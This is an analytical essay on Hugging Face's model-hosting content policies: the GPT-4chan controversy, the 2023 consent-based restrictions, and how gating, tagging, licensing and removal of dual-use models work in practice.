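# Hugging Face's 2023 content policy: consent, gating and the hosting of dual-use models

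## How Hugging Face moderated models before June 2023

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest website for sharing AI models. It started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot developer and later turned to hosting. People often call it the GitHub of machine learning, after the site where programmers share code. The Hub hosts more than 3 million models, along with datasets and demos, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion.

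A model uploaded to Hugging Face is mainly a file of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, train it further or pass it on, and Hugging Face has no control over that copy. The weights are stored in a repository, a page and file store with a full revision history. The owner can make the repository public or keep it private. Most repositories are supposed to have a model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell, who later joined Hugging Face, proposed the format with other researchers in 2019. Many pages also have a hosted demo, where visitors can try the model by typing something in, without downloading anything or writing code.

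Models on the Hugging Face Hub don't need approval before they are published. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) describes the Hub as the only popular model site that is open in this way. Moderation therefore begins after publication, usually with a complaint.

Complaints about models are harder to judge than complaints about comments because many models are dual-use, meaning that the same capabilities serve legitimate and harmful ends. A model that writes hate speech can supply examples for a hate-speech detector or be used in a harassment campaign. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a legal and policy study of sites like the Hub, Gorwa and Veale (2024) note that a moderator could judge a model by what the developer intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by misuse that seems likely. Intentions are the easiest to check, since the title and model card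 often reveal them. To find actual misuse, a moderator has to watch what happens off the site, and estimating likely misuse takes foresight that a small company may not have.

### The first terms of service

Hugging Face launched the Hub with no public terms. Its first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, had two sentences on moderation, which Gorwa and Veale reprint. Users could not post misleading or unlawful content, or content that infringed anyone's rights, and the company could remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion, if we have a concern".

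The clause gave no example of a concern, mentioned no measure short of removal, and did not treat models separately. In Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), which kept both sentences word for word, "Content" covers code, data and software as well as text and images, so the same rule applied to language models and comments. Hugging Face could remove any content it chose, and uploaders could not predict what it would remove.

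### GPT-4chan

The gap became a public problem in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Racism, antisemitism and misogyny are routine there. The training data contained 134.5 million posts from a period of three and a half years, according to Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Kilcher did not scrape the posts himself. Academics had published the dataset to help people study 4chan, and both it and GPT-J were free to download, according to Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*.

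Kilcher named the resulting model GPT-4chan and used bots to post its output on /pol/ without telling the board's users. According to Mellor, ten bots made about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of everything posted on the board. Users grew suspicious partly because some posts were empty. The model was imitating picture-only posts, but the bots could not post pictures.

On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the project and put the trained model on the Hub, but withheld the code for the bots. He warned in the model card that the model would very likely produce hate speech, and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, quoted in the online AI magazine The Gradient, confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release. Tunstall added that a feature for restricting access was not ready, and that the company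 probably should have asked Kilcher to wait for it.

The repository's discussion page soon filled up. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont posting as KCramer, opened the main thread, *Decision to Post*, by asking why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. She had also tried the hosted demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts, and described three of the responses as "off the rails". One was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

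Clément Delangue, the chief executive, answered in the same thread. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it if he had asked. (This fits with Tunstall's account if Kilcher had asked about the upload but not the bots.) But after a long internal debate, Hugging Face had decided to keep the model up, provided that the model card and video clearly warned about the problems of the model and of the board, and that the demo was off so the model would not be easier to use. Delangue thought that researchers could learn from it. Material from places like 4chan is already in the training data of large models, and a model trained on little else might help people find and remove that material's effects.

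Disabling the demo did not satisfy critics. One commenter replied that the real danger was the far larger volume of text that someone with the weights could generate and post automatically, as Kilcher had just demonstrated. This seems right, because disabling the demo stops curious visitors with no technical skill, but people who can build a bot would not have used it anyway. Another commenter, who wanted the weights removed, pointed out that users had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

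Delangue had mentioned in his reply that staff were working on a way to "gate" such models by making users request access, share contact details or accept terms before downloading. On 7 June they rushed out a first version and applied it to GPT-4chan. Delangue told reporters that the company had gone further and blocked all downloads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), published the same day. Any uploader can now set up a gate, which often requires only a username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

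By then GPT-4chan had been downloaded over 1,400 times, The Gradient reported, and several people had posted links to copies on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. On the model's discussion page, when a user complained that it would not load even after clicking through the gate, another replied that the supporting files were on GitHub and the weights on the Internet Archive. The takedown removed the most convenient and respectable copy, but readers of the discussion page could still find another.

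### Registered access or proof of harm

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, made the best-developed proposal in the thread. She saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan and testing it, but she objected to unrestricted access because Kilcher had already used the model to post tens of thousands of abusive comments on a forum with many teenage readers.

Oakden-Rayner wrote that medicine has an established way of sharing research material that could hurt people. To use certain medical datasets, researchers must register, describe their planned study and sign a data use agreement. For one of them, MIMIC, they must also pass a course in research ethics. She wanted a similar system for GPT-4chan and any later model that could cause harm. Elsewhere, she argued that "model custodians" such as Hugging Face should be accountable for the models they host.

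Her argument does show that a model's research value doesn't justify letting anyone download it. Researchers who wanted to study GPT-4chan could have applied for access. The Gradient adds that Kilcher didn't need a new feature for this, because he had invited researchers to contact him for the logs of the bots' conversations and could have shared the weights the same way.

The medical comparison is weaker on enforcement. A hospital researcher who breaks a data agreement must answer to an employer and an ethics board. Vee observes that Kilcher had neither, and the same must be true of many Hub users. Somebody also has to read the applications, and Oakden-Rayner did not say who would do so on a site where anyone can upload.

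Kilcher asked her for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that came from access to GPT-4chan. He also required that the harm not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words, all of which were freely available. These two demands deserve different answers.

One argument is that critics should show harm that has already happened. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that this missed the point because the harm was so obviously foreseeable. The Gradient compared Kilcher to someone who publishes a kit for spreading malware and, days later, defends it by saying that nobody has yet shown any damage. I find the demand hard to defend as a general rule, because a host that waited for a documented victim would always act after the copies had spread.

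The other demand, for a harm that existing models could not already cause, is much more reasonable. If a determined person can get the same capability from GPT-J and a public dataset, blocking GPT-4chan protects few people. The Gradient answered that Kilcher had spared would-be harassers the work of tuning a model and figuring out how to run it on a server, which is not trivial for a programmer who is new to AI. Kilcher granted that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), he described the withheld bot code as "engineering-wise the hard part", and he told Vice that the model was difficult to aim at a particular target.

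Neither side measured how much labour the download saved, so this part of the dispute remained unresolved. Kilcher's question shows that the block could only slow people down, but not that the release was harmless. Nor is it a reason to prefer open downloads to registered access, which would have served the research just as well.

GPT-4chan's research value is also doubtful. Kilcher and Delangue both pointed to its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where it beat GPT-J and GPT-3. But The Gradient explained that all of these models do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning that merely made the answers more random would raise the score. Vee still counts this as a legitimate contribution, since it exposes a weak benchmark. A later model trained on the same 4chan board, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*,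 scored 7.79 points lower on TruthfulQA than the model it was built from. Its base model was different from GPT-4chan's, so this is not a replication, but it gives little reason to think that training on 4chan makes a model more truthful.

### Why the block stayed

About two weeks after GPT-4chan's release, Hugging Face staff announced that the model would remain unavailable. The next day, the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quoted them as explaining that they had found no licence or gate that would "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes".

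Hugging Face's staff seem to have treated GPT-4chan as an extreme case, because its most obvious use was harmful and its author had just demonstrated that use. If "ensure" is taken literally, their stated reason would count against gating any dual-use model. A gate can record who took a file and what they promised, and a licence gives the owner grounds for complaint if somebody breaks it, but neither can control what a person does with weights on their own machine. Hugging Face continued to offer gates, so it did not apply the reason that strictly.

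Even so, the Hub now hosts something close to what Oakden-Rayner asked for. *Yotsuba*, which frzr-labs present as an improved GPT-4chan, is available only case by case, to "verifiably legitimate researchers", institutions and safety teams. Its licence forbids showing the output to anyone who has not agreed to see it. The uploaders, who also made the model, vet the applicants themselves.

Other researchers wanted a professional norm as well as a platform decision. On 21 June, Percy Liang of Stanford and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Vee notes that most signatories came from established institutions, and asks whether any "AI community" exists that could bind the far larger number of people who work with open models on their own. If not, the decision is left to whoever hosts the model.

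### The August 2022 policy

Hugging Face published a fuller content policy that August, two months after GPT-4chan. It split what users post into "human" content, such as comments and discussions, and "technical" content, such as models and datasets. Gorwa and Veale found clear guidelines for human content. For technical content, the company only invited public discussion and feedback. It published no principles for judging models and datasets, so someone with a model similar to GPT-4chan still could not look up whether it would be allowed.

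Public discussion of GPT-4chan exposed the flaw in relying on a disabled demo and moved Hugging Face from a warning label to a full block within days. But it was slow compared with the downloads, and it was hard on the people who took part. Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic abuse after criticising Kilcher, who condemned the abuse. A procedure that depends on volunteers arguing against a model in public will miss the models that nobody is willing to argue about. Hugging Face moderated models and comments separately until June 2023, when it brought both under a single list of restrictions in *Announcing our new Community Policy*.

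## What the 2023 policy restricts and what it means by consent

On 15 June 2023 Hugging Face announced a rewritten content policy that applied the same rules to comments and "ML artifacts", the policy's term for models, datasets and demos. The announcement is short and mostly about values. It explains why the company made consent a core value, and mentions neither gating nor dual-use models. The rules are in the policy itself, and Gorwa and Veale reprint its list of restrictions as it stood in August 2023.

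That list has 18 categories of content that Hugging Face does not allow on the Hub. The company can also "moderate" content outside the list, for instance by limiting access to an artifact instead of removing it. It said that when doing so it would consider the artifact's origin, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, published the same year, gives the same three considerations. GPT-4chan would have done badly on all three, since it was trained on 4chan posts and its developer released it openly after flooding a forum with its output.

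All three considerations concern things that have already happened. These are easier to check than predictions, but a newly uploaded model has no record of use, and its developers may have done little with it except upload it. The announcement itself says that machine learning, even more than static content, needs in-depth analysis "to foresee possible harms". A model's origin can hint at future harms, but the other two considerations give a moderator little help in foreseeing them.

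### The 18 restricted categories

The policy lists its categories without grouping them, but they involve quite different tests. The table groups them by what a moderator would have to establish.

| What a moderator has to establish | Restricted categories, August 2023 |
|---|---|
| The content's purpose | Code designed to damage or break into computers; malware; proxies designed mainly to get around a provider's restrictions |
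| Actual harm or misuse | Content that harms others; harassment, demeaning content and bullying; spam; cryptomining |
| Promotion of something | Discrimination or hate speech; violence, suffering or humiliation; unlawful or fraudulent currencies and investments; high-risk activities such as weapons development |
| Breach of a law, right or licence | Unlawful, defamatory, fraudulent or intentionally deceptive content; sexual content involving minors; content published without the explicit consent of the people represented; infringement of a third party's rights or a licence; violation of privacy; violation of any applicable law |
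| A mixture | Sexual content used or created for harassment or bullying, or without the explicit consent of the people represented |

Some placements are debatable. Whether content is "intentionally deceptive" depends on its author's purpose as well as the law, and the ban on sexual content involving minors applies regardless of purpose or effect.

The word "promotes" is the hardest to interpret. Gorwa and Veale think it covers both what a model is for and what people do with it. A comment promotes gambling if it recommends gambling, but a model produces nothing until somebody prompts it. A moderator could go by the model card, the training data or the typical output, and these may lead to different conclusions. The clause on high-risk activities names "weapons development, self-harm, suicide, gambling, plagiarism, scams or pseudo-pharmaceuticals", without ranking them by severity. An uploader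 can tell from this that a model advertised for designing bombs is not allowed, but the clause gives very little guidance to someone with a good chemistry model.

Other categories are so broad that they hardly limit the company. "Content that harms others" could describe almost anything that draws a complaint, and Gorwa and Veale note that the clause on applicable law seems to include the laws of every country. The 2023 policy gives uploaders examples, which the 2021 terms did not, but Hugging Face kept most of its discretion.

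### Intended, realised and potential use

Gorwa and Veale compare their three ways of judging a model, by intended use, realised misuse or potential use, to different standards of legal liability. A host that judges by intended use applies something like a test of intent. One that judges by realised misuse applies a test of knowledge, stepping in once it learns of the misuse, whatever the developer meant. Potential use is closer to strict liability, because a model's capabilities can count against it even if the developer meant well and nobody has misused it.

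The 2023 list relies heavily on intended use ("designed", "created for") and actual use ("harms", "used"). No category restricts a model simply because of what it could do. The closest is the clause on content that "attempts to transmit or generate" malicious code, but a general coding model that can write a virus on request is not obviously attempting to generate one.

A model's potential use does matter under the policy's clause on applicable law. British terrorism law covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, and Gorwa and Veale think a language model that can rephrase *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a manual with bomb-making instructions, would probably meet that standard. British law on child abuse images extends to data "capable of conversion" into such an image, which could cover some image models. But these laws deal only with subjects that legislators have singled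 out, and they are also very broad. If Hugging Face applied the terrorism standard literally, it would have to restrict many capable language models, including ones with no connection to terrorism.

### What consent covers

Consent has two senses in the announcement. The first is about what users see, so that a visitor should not come across pornography, for example, without having chosen to. The second is about how "people's identities and expressions are represented", which would cover a face or a voice and perhaps also someone's writing or art.

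Hugging Face relied on consent mainly because the law was unsettled. Machine learning had raised new questions about people's rights over their work, image and privacy, and the company wanted an approach that allowed for later changes in technology and law. It also argued that consent puts the individual's agency and "subjective experiences" first, and that thinking about consent encourages people to act before harm occurs and to consider cultural context.

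This argument works well for deepfakes. A woman who finds a model of herself on the Hub only has to say that she did not agree to it, without proving damage or identifying a statute that covers her case. Requiring consent also lets one performer license her likeness while another refuses. Because the policy requires *explicit* consent, silence counts as a refusal, at least on paper.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) suggest that hosting sites could require uploaders to state whether the person depicted has agreed, and to provide evidence before the model goes online. Without such a check, enforcing the consent rule depends on the person depicted finding the model or somebody else reporting it.

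Consent is also less prominent in the list than in the announcement. Only two of the 18 categories mention it, and both refer to the consent of the people represented. None covers a viewer's consent to see something, which is more a matter of labels and warnings than of bans.

One of those two categories, "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", is extremely broad, because it includes content that isn't sexual, deceptive or even unflattering. Taken literally, it would bar most large collections of photographs with people in them, as well as political satire. In 2025, the technology news site 404 Media found likeness models (models made to reproduce a particular real person) on the Hub, including two of Vladimir Putin. People might well want these to mock him, and he shouldn't be able to block them by withholding consent.

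### An actress's likeness and a general image model

If someone uploads a LoRA, a small file that adapts a larger image model, with a name indicating that it produces pornographic pictures of a particular actress who has not agreed, the 2023 list restricts it both as sexual content created without her explicit consent and as content published without it. The file holds only numbers, but the list covers models as well as images, and the sexual-content clause would do very little about models if it applied only to finished pictures. A moderator can see the intended use from the file name and doesn't need to wait until a picture circulates. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) describes dozens of such files on the Hub, with explicit names, and treats them all as violations.

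It is harder to tell whether a likeness model breaks the sexual-content clause when its file name isn't sexual. Hawkins and colleagues found that many likeness models were not openly promoted as sexual, although some uploaders had usernames containing words like "playboy" or "hotties". They concluded that many of the models probably broke the clause. All the models of identifiable people probably broke the broader consent clause, whatever the uploaders intended, because none of the model cards the researchers examined mentioned consent.

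Neither clause covers a general image model that could make the same picture of the actress, because it represents nobody in particular and its developers may have meant it for illustration or photo editing. Yet general and specialised models often differ little in what they can produce. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) used 34 harmful prompts to test 170 image models that their developers advertised for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, along with 18 of the general models they were built on. Another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07, while the advertised models averaged 3.12 over all the prompts and 3.42 on prompts that matched their speciality.

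These scores don't measure resemblance to a real person, which is what a likeness LoRA adds. A general model may not be able to depict a little-known actress accurately. But training a LoRA can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes, according to Hawkins and colleagues, and an image-editing model needs no extra training because the user supplies a photograph. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that seven of the nine models behind the leading image-editing demos on the Hub made the person in an AI-generated picture topless when prompted.

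So the list treats two files that can produce the same picture differently, mainly because of what their developers intended. There is a reasonable case for this, since removing a LoRA made for pornography of one actress would barely affect legitimate users, whereas removing a general image model would affect everyone who illustrates or edits with it. But the actress is no better off if the picture came from the general model. Gorwa and Veale raise the legal version of this problem. They ask whether a model counts as equivalent to an image it could produce once it comes with a suitable prompt, once such prompts are public, or as soon as it has the ability to produce the image. Hugging Face's list seems to require more than that ability.

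The looser moderation process could still apply to the general model, since evidence that people mostly use it to undress strangers would concern its use. Consent is also useful for defining what a safeguard should block, namely sexual pictures of real people who have not agreed to them, but not for deciding whether Hugging Face should host the model.

### A model that could help with a weapon

Consent is much less useful for judging a language model that can provide enough chemistry to help someone build a weapon. Suppose its developers trained it for general use, its model card doesn't mention weapons, and nobody has yet misused it. The high-risk clause covers content that "promotes" weapons development, and answering a question is not promotion in the ordinary sense. With no harmful intention or actual misuse, the only concern is potential use.

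The model does not depict anyone who could give or refuse consent. Users want the answers they ask for, so their consent to what they see is not a problem either. Chemists might object to the use of their papers as training data, but they could object just as strongly to a harmless model trained on the same papers. The people a weapon might kill do not appear in the model, and nobody can identify them in advance.

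Hugging Face could reply with a wider idea of consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes Hugging Face's ethics group as saying that "consentful" technology supports the self-determination of people who "use and are affected by" it. Those people include possible victims, so on this view an uploader and a downloader can't settle the matter between themselves.

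Asking whether potential victims would consent doesn't help a moderator decide between models, because everyone would refuse to be the victim of an attack, whether the model repeats a textbook or supplies a step the attacker could not have found elsewhere. The moderator has to estimate how likely misuse is, how bad it would be and how much the model adds to what is already available, then weigh that against the loss to legitimate users. Of the three considerations in the moderation process, handling comes closest to covering this, because a moderator could check whether the developers tested for dangerous abilities and limited access accordingly.

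### What is left of the 2023 list

Hugging Face has since rewritten the list. The policy is now dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and last captured this document in October 2026. Restricted content now means "clear violations" that are "subject to immediate action", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Much of the new detail concerns abuse of the site itself, such as unauthorised bots and rewards for likes.

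The policy still bars sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The phrase "of the people represented" is gone, but it is hard to see who else's consent the clause could mean, so the LoRA of the actress is still restricted.

Hugging Face has very probably removed the broader consent clause. Hawkins and colleagues quoted it as current in a study of models uploaded up to December 2024, but in July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people. The privacy and intellectual property section, where one would expect such a ban, now mentions explicit permission only for publishing private information such as a home address. This evidence is consistent with a removal in the April 2025 rewrite.

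Wang and colleagues seem to disagree, because they record all seven hosting policies they studied, including Hugging Face's, as prohibiting or restricting "real-person likeness/deepfakes". But the two readings can both be right, because that category includes any policy that restricts sexual or deceptive deepfakes, even one that permits a harmless likeness.

In May 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models of real people, and its users moved more than 5,000 of them to the Hub. The 2023 clause would have covered all of them. Under the newer text, somebody has to show that a model is sexual, deceptive or otherwise in breach, and many of the files had uninformative names like "Test model". *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) treats the whole collection as a violation of the rules on sexual content. That is a fair inference from where the models came from and what people made with them,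 but for a single file, such a violation is harder to establish than a lack of consent. The newer text would probably allow the Putin models, which is an improvement.

It is less clear whether the weapons clause remains in the policy. ConductAtlas quotes sections on abusive content, privacy and intellectual property, and misuse of the platform, and none of them includes it. But ConductAtlas omits part of the list, including an item on unlawful and deceptive content that 404 Media quotes, and a clause on high-risk activities could easily appear next to that item. The sections ConductAtlas quotes do ban "Terrorist Content", which the 2023 list did not name separately.

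If the clause has been removed, a model that could help with a weapon would usually fall under Hugging Face's general power to moderate other content. The company now states that "we hold consent as a core value" in assessing such content, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. Hugging Face would then be offering consent as its guide for assessing models where consent is least useful.

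The current policy directly addresses potential use in one place, a duty added after pressure from Australia. Uploaders must take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their content "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This applies even to a general image model with an innocent purpose, and it might apply to the chemistry model if "pro-terror material" includes instructions for an attack. The duty does not cover sexual pictures of adults, so the general model that could make nude pictures of the actress is still judged mainly by what its developers say it is for.

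## How a reported model is labelled, gated or removed

Suppose a security researcher fine-tunes an open language model on real phishing emails and uploads it to the Hub so that others can test their spam filters. A visitor tries the model, gets a convincing fake message from a bank and reports it. The current policy lists phishing as an example of intentionally deceptive content, but this model's stated purpose is to stop phishing, so it is not an obvious violation. Staff have several options short of removing it.

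Hugging Face listed options for handling a reported model in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, which seems to predate the June 2023 policy because Hugging Face's news list places it between a magazine article from 22 March 2023 and a tweet from May. The June announcement describes only a general approach, in which Hugging Face encourages users and repository owners to resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". The company has since changed some of the steps.

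### From report to decision

To report a model, a user opens the menu on its page, chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and describes the problem. This opens a public discussion on the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* documentation as of September 2026. The newsletter describes much the same procedure. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

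A public discussion suits the phishing model because the researcher can explain the project, other security specialists can say whether they find the model useful, and everyone may agree that a clearer model card is enough. In the newsletter, Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports, especially when the reporter has taken the time to describe the problem.

Reporting is much worse for a woman who has found a pornographic model of herself, because her complaint may draw more attention to the model and the first person to answer may be the one who made it. Moderators can close a discussion that becomes hateful or abusive, and ConductAtlas' *Reports are subject to Content Policy* (2026) confirms that reports must follow the same rules as other posts, but neither rule gives her any privacy.

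If the discussion doesn't settle the matter, staff choose a measure. The newsletter lists measures for models that the community has flagged as high risk. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes a different list from the current policy.

| Measure | Newsletter, spring 2023 | Policy text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the artifact | Owners should make reasonable efforts to address reports | Staff may ask the owner to cooperate or modify it |
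| Lower visibility | In the trending tab and feeds | "Unranking" |
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Users can propose it, and the repository's authors approve it | Staff may add it |
| Gating | Staff may ask the owner to turn it on | Not listed |
| Making the repository private | Staff may ask the owner to do it | Not listed |
| Disabling access | Listed | Listed, along with removal |
| Action against the user | Not listed | Restricted interactions, suspension or termination |

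The policy's list is open-ended, so staff can still ask for a model to be gated, but an uploader who reads only the policy would not learn that this could happen.

Unranking the phishing model would do little. It would make the model harder to find by browsing, but a scammer who already has the link could still download it. The policy text still included unranking in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026).

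The "Not For All Audiences" tag would do even less. Visitors to a tagged repository see a pop-up and have to click "View Content" to continue, and users can turn the pop-up off permanently in their settings. This makes sense for the sexual or violent content Hugging Face created the tag for. But a fake bank email doesn't hurt anyone who sees it on the Hub. It puts the people who receive it in their inbox at risk, and the pop-up doesn't warn them.

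The other measures restrict downloads. If the owner makes the repository private, outsiders lose access but the owner keeps the files online. Staff can also shut outsiders out by disabling access, without the owner's agreement.

Who decides to gate a model is less clear. In a shorter version of the newsletter, Hugging Face lists "gating access" among its own options, whereas in the version on its blog, staff ask the owner to enable the gate. Staff can impose a gate themselves, as they did with GPT-4chan. If they now only ask and the owner refuses, they must either leave the model open or block everyone from it.

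An owner who disagrees with a decision can email Hugging Face's legal team with arguments and evidence. The company promises to review the complaint but sets no deadline, according to ConductAtlas, and the policy gives no notice period for suspending an account. A suspension could cut someone off from every model they host there. According to ConductAtlas, users in the European Union can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company.

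Copyright complaints follow a separate process with a clearer timetable. After a rights holder sends a takedown notice, the uploader can send a counter-notification. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, the rights holder has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives in a repository on the Hub. People depicted in likeness models often can't use the copyright process, because the photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph.

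### How gating works

Gating fits the phishing model better than the other measures because people who work on spam filters can still get the model. The owner turns on the gate in the model's settings and receives the username and email address of everyone who requests access. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to whole organisations. It describes early research models as a common use for gates.

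The owner can approve access requests automatically or manually. Automatic approval is the default, and it lets in every user who shares their details. If asked to gate the phishing model, the researcher could therefore comply without turning anyone away.

With manual approval, the owner accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user cannot ask again. According to Hugging Face's instructions for gating groups of repositories, the owner can also withdraw access, even if it was granted automatically, and download a report on access requests. An option added in 2026 and described in Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos* lets an organisation gate its own members too, except administrators and the repository's creator.

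Meta used a stricter system for Llama 2, the family of language models it released in July 2023. Users first applied on Meta's website and accepted its licence. They then requested access on the Hub from an account with the same email address. The Hub gave access only to users Meta had approved.

Later Llama models may not have had this link. In 2025, Shao's *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face* asked the company to sync the two systems, because Meta had approved the application but the Hub still refused access. Another user replied that the two approvals were probably independent.

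A gate binds people who download the model to the owner's terms, and it also discourages casual users. Someone who wants to prank a colleague may not bother to fill in a form, or may not want to be on a list of people who downloaded a phishing model.

A gate doesn't verify anyone's identity. Email addresses are easy to create, and professional phishers have many of them. Owners can read what applicants write about themselves, but most of it is hard to check. In 2026 the user landrock0720 asked Meta to reconsider a rejected request for one of its image models, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. The user gave "Independent Researcher" as an affiliation and described a project on labelling pictures of industrial materials, which may well be true but which anyone could have written.

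A gate also cannot recall copies that people already have, and sometimes the Hub itself hosts an ungated copy. In 2024, in the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user complained of a long wait for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Another user suggested looking for ungated versions, such as those uploaded by unsloth. Neither user seems to have had a harmful purpose, and going around the gate was easier than waiting.

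Gorwa and Veale criticise gating as "friction theatre", an inconvenience that looks like a safeguard. The criticism seems fair when approval is automatic, but it is too harsh when the model's owner checks applicants, for example by writing to them at a university address.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, grants that gating downloadable models is "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share within their circles and the owner can't see who passes the weights on. But she argues that a gate is still a barrier to sharing. She is right, but a gate is much more useful if it is there from the start. If the researcher gates the phishing model before anyone downloads it, every copy starts with someone they approved. A gate added after a public complaint comes too late for that, as it did with GPT-4chan.

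### Licences and the Xi Jinping models

A licence can forbid particular uses without restricting downloads. Under a behavioural-use licence such as OpenRAIL, anyone may use, change and share a model if they avoid the uses it forbids and pass the same restrictions on to others. In the newsletter, Hugging Face promotes these licences and gives BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, as an example. The researcher could release the phishing model under a licence that forbids sending its emails to people who haven't agreed to a test.

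Breaches of such a licence in private use usually stay hidden, but if somebody publishes a new model that breaks it, the host can take that model down. Hugging Face's 2023 list of restricted content included licence infringement, so breaking a developer's own licence terms also broke the site's rules.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed singing voice models that could make a song sound as if Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, was singing it. The company cited a licence's ban on political use. Under that ban, it doesn't matter whether the songs would fool a listener or did any harm.

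This worries people who want to protect satire. Making a head of state sing something silly is a familiar political joke, and a ban on political use covers mockery as well as propaganda. A developer might include such a ban only to avoid trouble with their own government, but if a global host enforces it, it also applies to people in countries where the joke is legal. Anyone who dislikes the joke also only has to point to the licence to complain.

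Hugging Face has probably dropped the broad consent clause, which would have barred these models too. Even without the clause, satirists aren't fully protected, because a licence could forbid what the policy allows.

One reasonable argument for enforcing the licence anyway is that people who build on somebody else's work accept its terms. A host that ignored those terms would also weaken licences that forbid harassment or fraud. But Hugging Face doesn't have to treat every forbidden use as equally important. It could act on its own when someone reports a breach of a harassment ban, and wait for a formal legal claim before enforcing a ban on political use.

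### The case for openness

Openness advocates also have broader objections. These concern licences, moderation and legal liability in general, and are not responses to the June 2023 announcement.

One objection to behavioural-use licences is that they aren't open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that a licence not restrict the fields in which people may use a program, but behavioural-use licences do. Everyone who builds on the model also has to accept the restrictions, pass them on, and guess how the original developer would interpret words like "political".

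Hugging Face mostly avoids the argument over which models count as "open source". In its *Written evidence (LLM0019)* to the UK Parliament, the company notes that people disagree about what makes a model open source, and prefers to discuss "open models more broadly". This is sensible as terminology, but it doesn't answer the complaint that somebody else decides which uses of a model are acceptable.

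Another objection is that the company's discretion is too vague. Hugging Face can moderate content that its policy doesn't list in order to meet "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", as quoted by ConductAtlas. Uploaders can't check a model against a challenge that nobody has described yet, and the list of penalties is open-ended, so it is hard to predict what will happen to a borderline model.

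Hugging Face says it examines potential harm case by case because a model's effects depend on its context. Some discretion seems unavoidable, since no list written in advance would cover every new kind of model. But the company could make its decisions easier to predict by publishing past ones. The public discussion shows the complaint and the owner's reply, but not necessarily why staff acted as they did. ConductAtlas points out that EU law already requires platforms to give affected users a statement of reasons. A public archive of those statements, like the one for takedown notices, would help people who later upload similar models.

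Openness advocates also object to restricting a tool because other people might misuse it. A passage that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog compares models to web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose developers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them. According to the passage, only big businesses could afford to make such tools if the law made developers liable for misuse.

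The passage is about liability, and losing a page on the Hub is much less serious than losing a lawsuit. The comparison with a calculator still gives some reason not to remove a general language model, which has many uses. It is less convincing for the phishing model, which was designed to write fake bank emails. But that narrow purpose also makes the model useful for testing spam filters, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Hugging Face should restrict it.

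Some people would prefer to share models without a host, through Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer network in which users' computers store the files and pass them on, so no central company can gate or remove them. This would protect the Xi Jinping models from a licence complaint, but it would also leave an actress with no one to ask to remove a pornographic model of her. Shoggoth is therefore a good answer to bad moderation only if moderators' mistakes are worse than having no moderators.

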